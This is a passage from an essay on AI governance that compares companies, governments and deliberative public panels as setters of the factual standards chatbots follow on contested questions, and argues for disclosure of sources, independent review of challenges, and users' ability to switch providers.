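Juries suggest that the public can do more than vote on values. Coyne mentions Estlund's view that we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select them. Jurors vote on facts only after hearing the evidence and both sides' arguments, whereas the raters in the sortition experiment heard neither. A panel that spent a weekend questioning economists probably couldn't work out the effect of a minimum wage, but it could judge whether the economists really disagreed and whether a proposed answer described their disagreement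 fairly. Such panels would be slow and expensive, so a company could use them only for a few important disputes.

Letting the public set the standard also raises the question of which public to consult. A panel representing the United States has no special claim to decide what a chatbot tells people in Ghana, and a panel representing the whole world would outvote most countries on their own affairs.

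### Disclosure, challenge and exit

Being right does not by itself give the company, the state or the public the authority to set the standard. But people can have good reason to accept a standard they didn't choose if they can find out what it is, challenge it and switch to an alternative.

The OMB memo already lists much of what outsiders would need to know, including standing instructions, filters and tests for bias, although this information goes to agencies and not to the public. For contested questions, a company could publish the sources its raters accept, the instructions they follow and how often they disagree. However, people who know how a company picks its sources can try to get their own onto the list. A government that requires such disclosure should ask only for facts. Sayyed notes that American law allows the state to require factual and uncontroversial statements from businesses.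 A company can state that its vaccine answers follow certain medical bodies, but the government can't make it confess to putting ideology before truth.

A right to challenge a label is worth little if nobody has to answer the complaint. Someone other than the person who set the label should review the complaint, give reasons and, if the label was wrong, correct the model within a stated time. Facebook took fifteen weeks to stop removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, even though it had published the rule. A public panel needs the same safeguard, since a new study can make an earlier verdict obsolete. A challenge to a government's label has to go to a court that the government doesn't control.

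The company, the state and the public differ most in how easily people can escape the standard each sets. A user can leave a company's chatbot in a minute, though leaving achieves little if the alternatives use the same sources and training text. If the state imposes a standard on every model, nobody can escape it by switching, so a state has to disclose more than a company does and give people better ways to challenge the standard. Switching also protects only the person who switches. Parents are free to move to a chatbot that tells them vaccines cause autism, but their child may then go unvaccinated and catch measles.

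Suppose an economist notices that a chatbot never mentions the studies that found job losses after a minimum wage rise. If the company publishes its list of sources, she can see that the studies are missing and ask why. If the company gives no good reason, she can say so publicly, and users who care can choose a competitor that includes the studies. If a government had written the list for every company, all the competitors would leave out the same studies, and most users would never learn that anything was missing.
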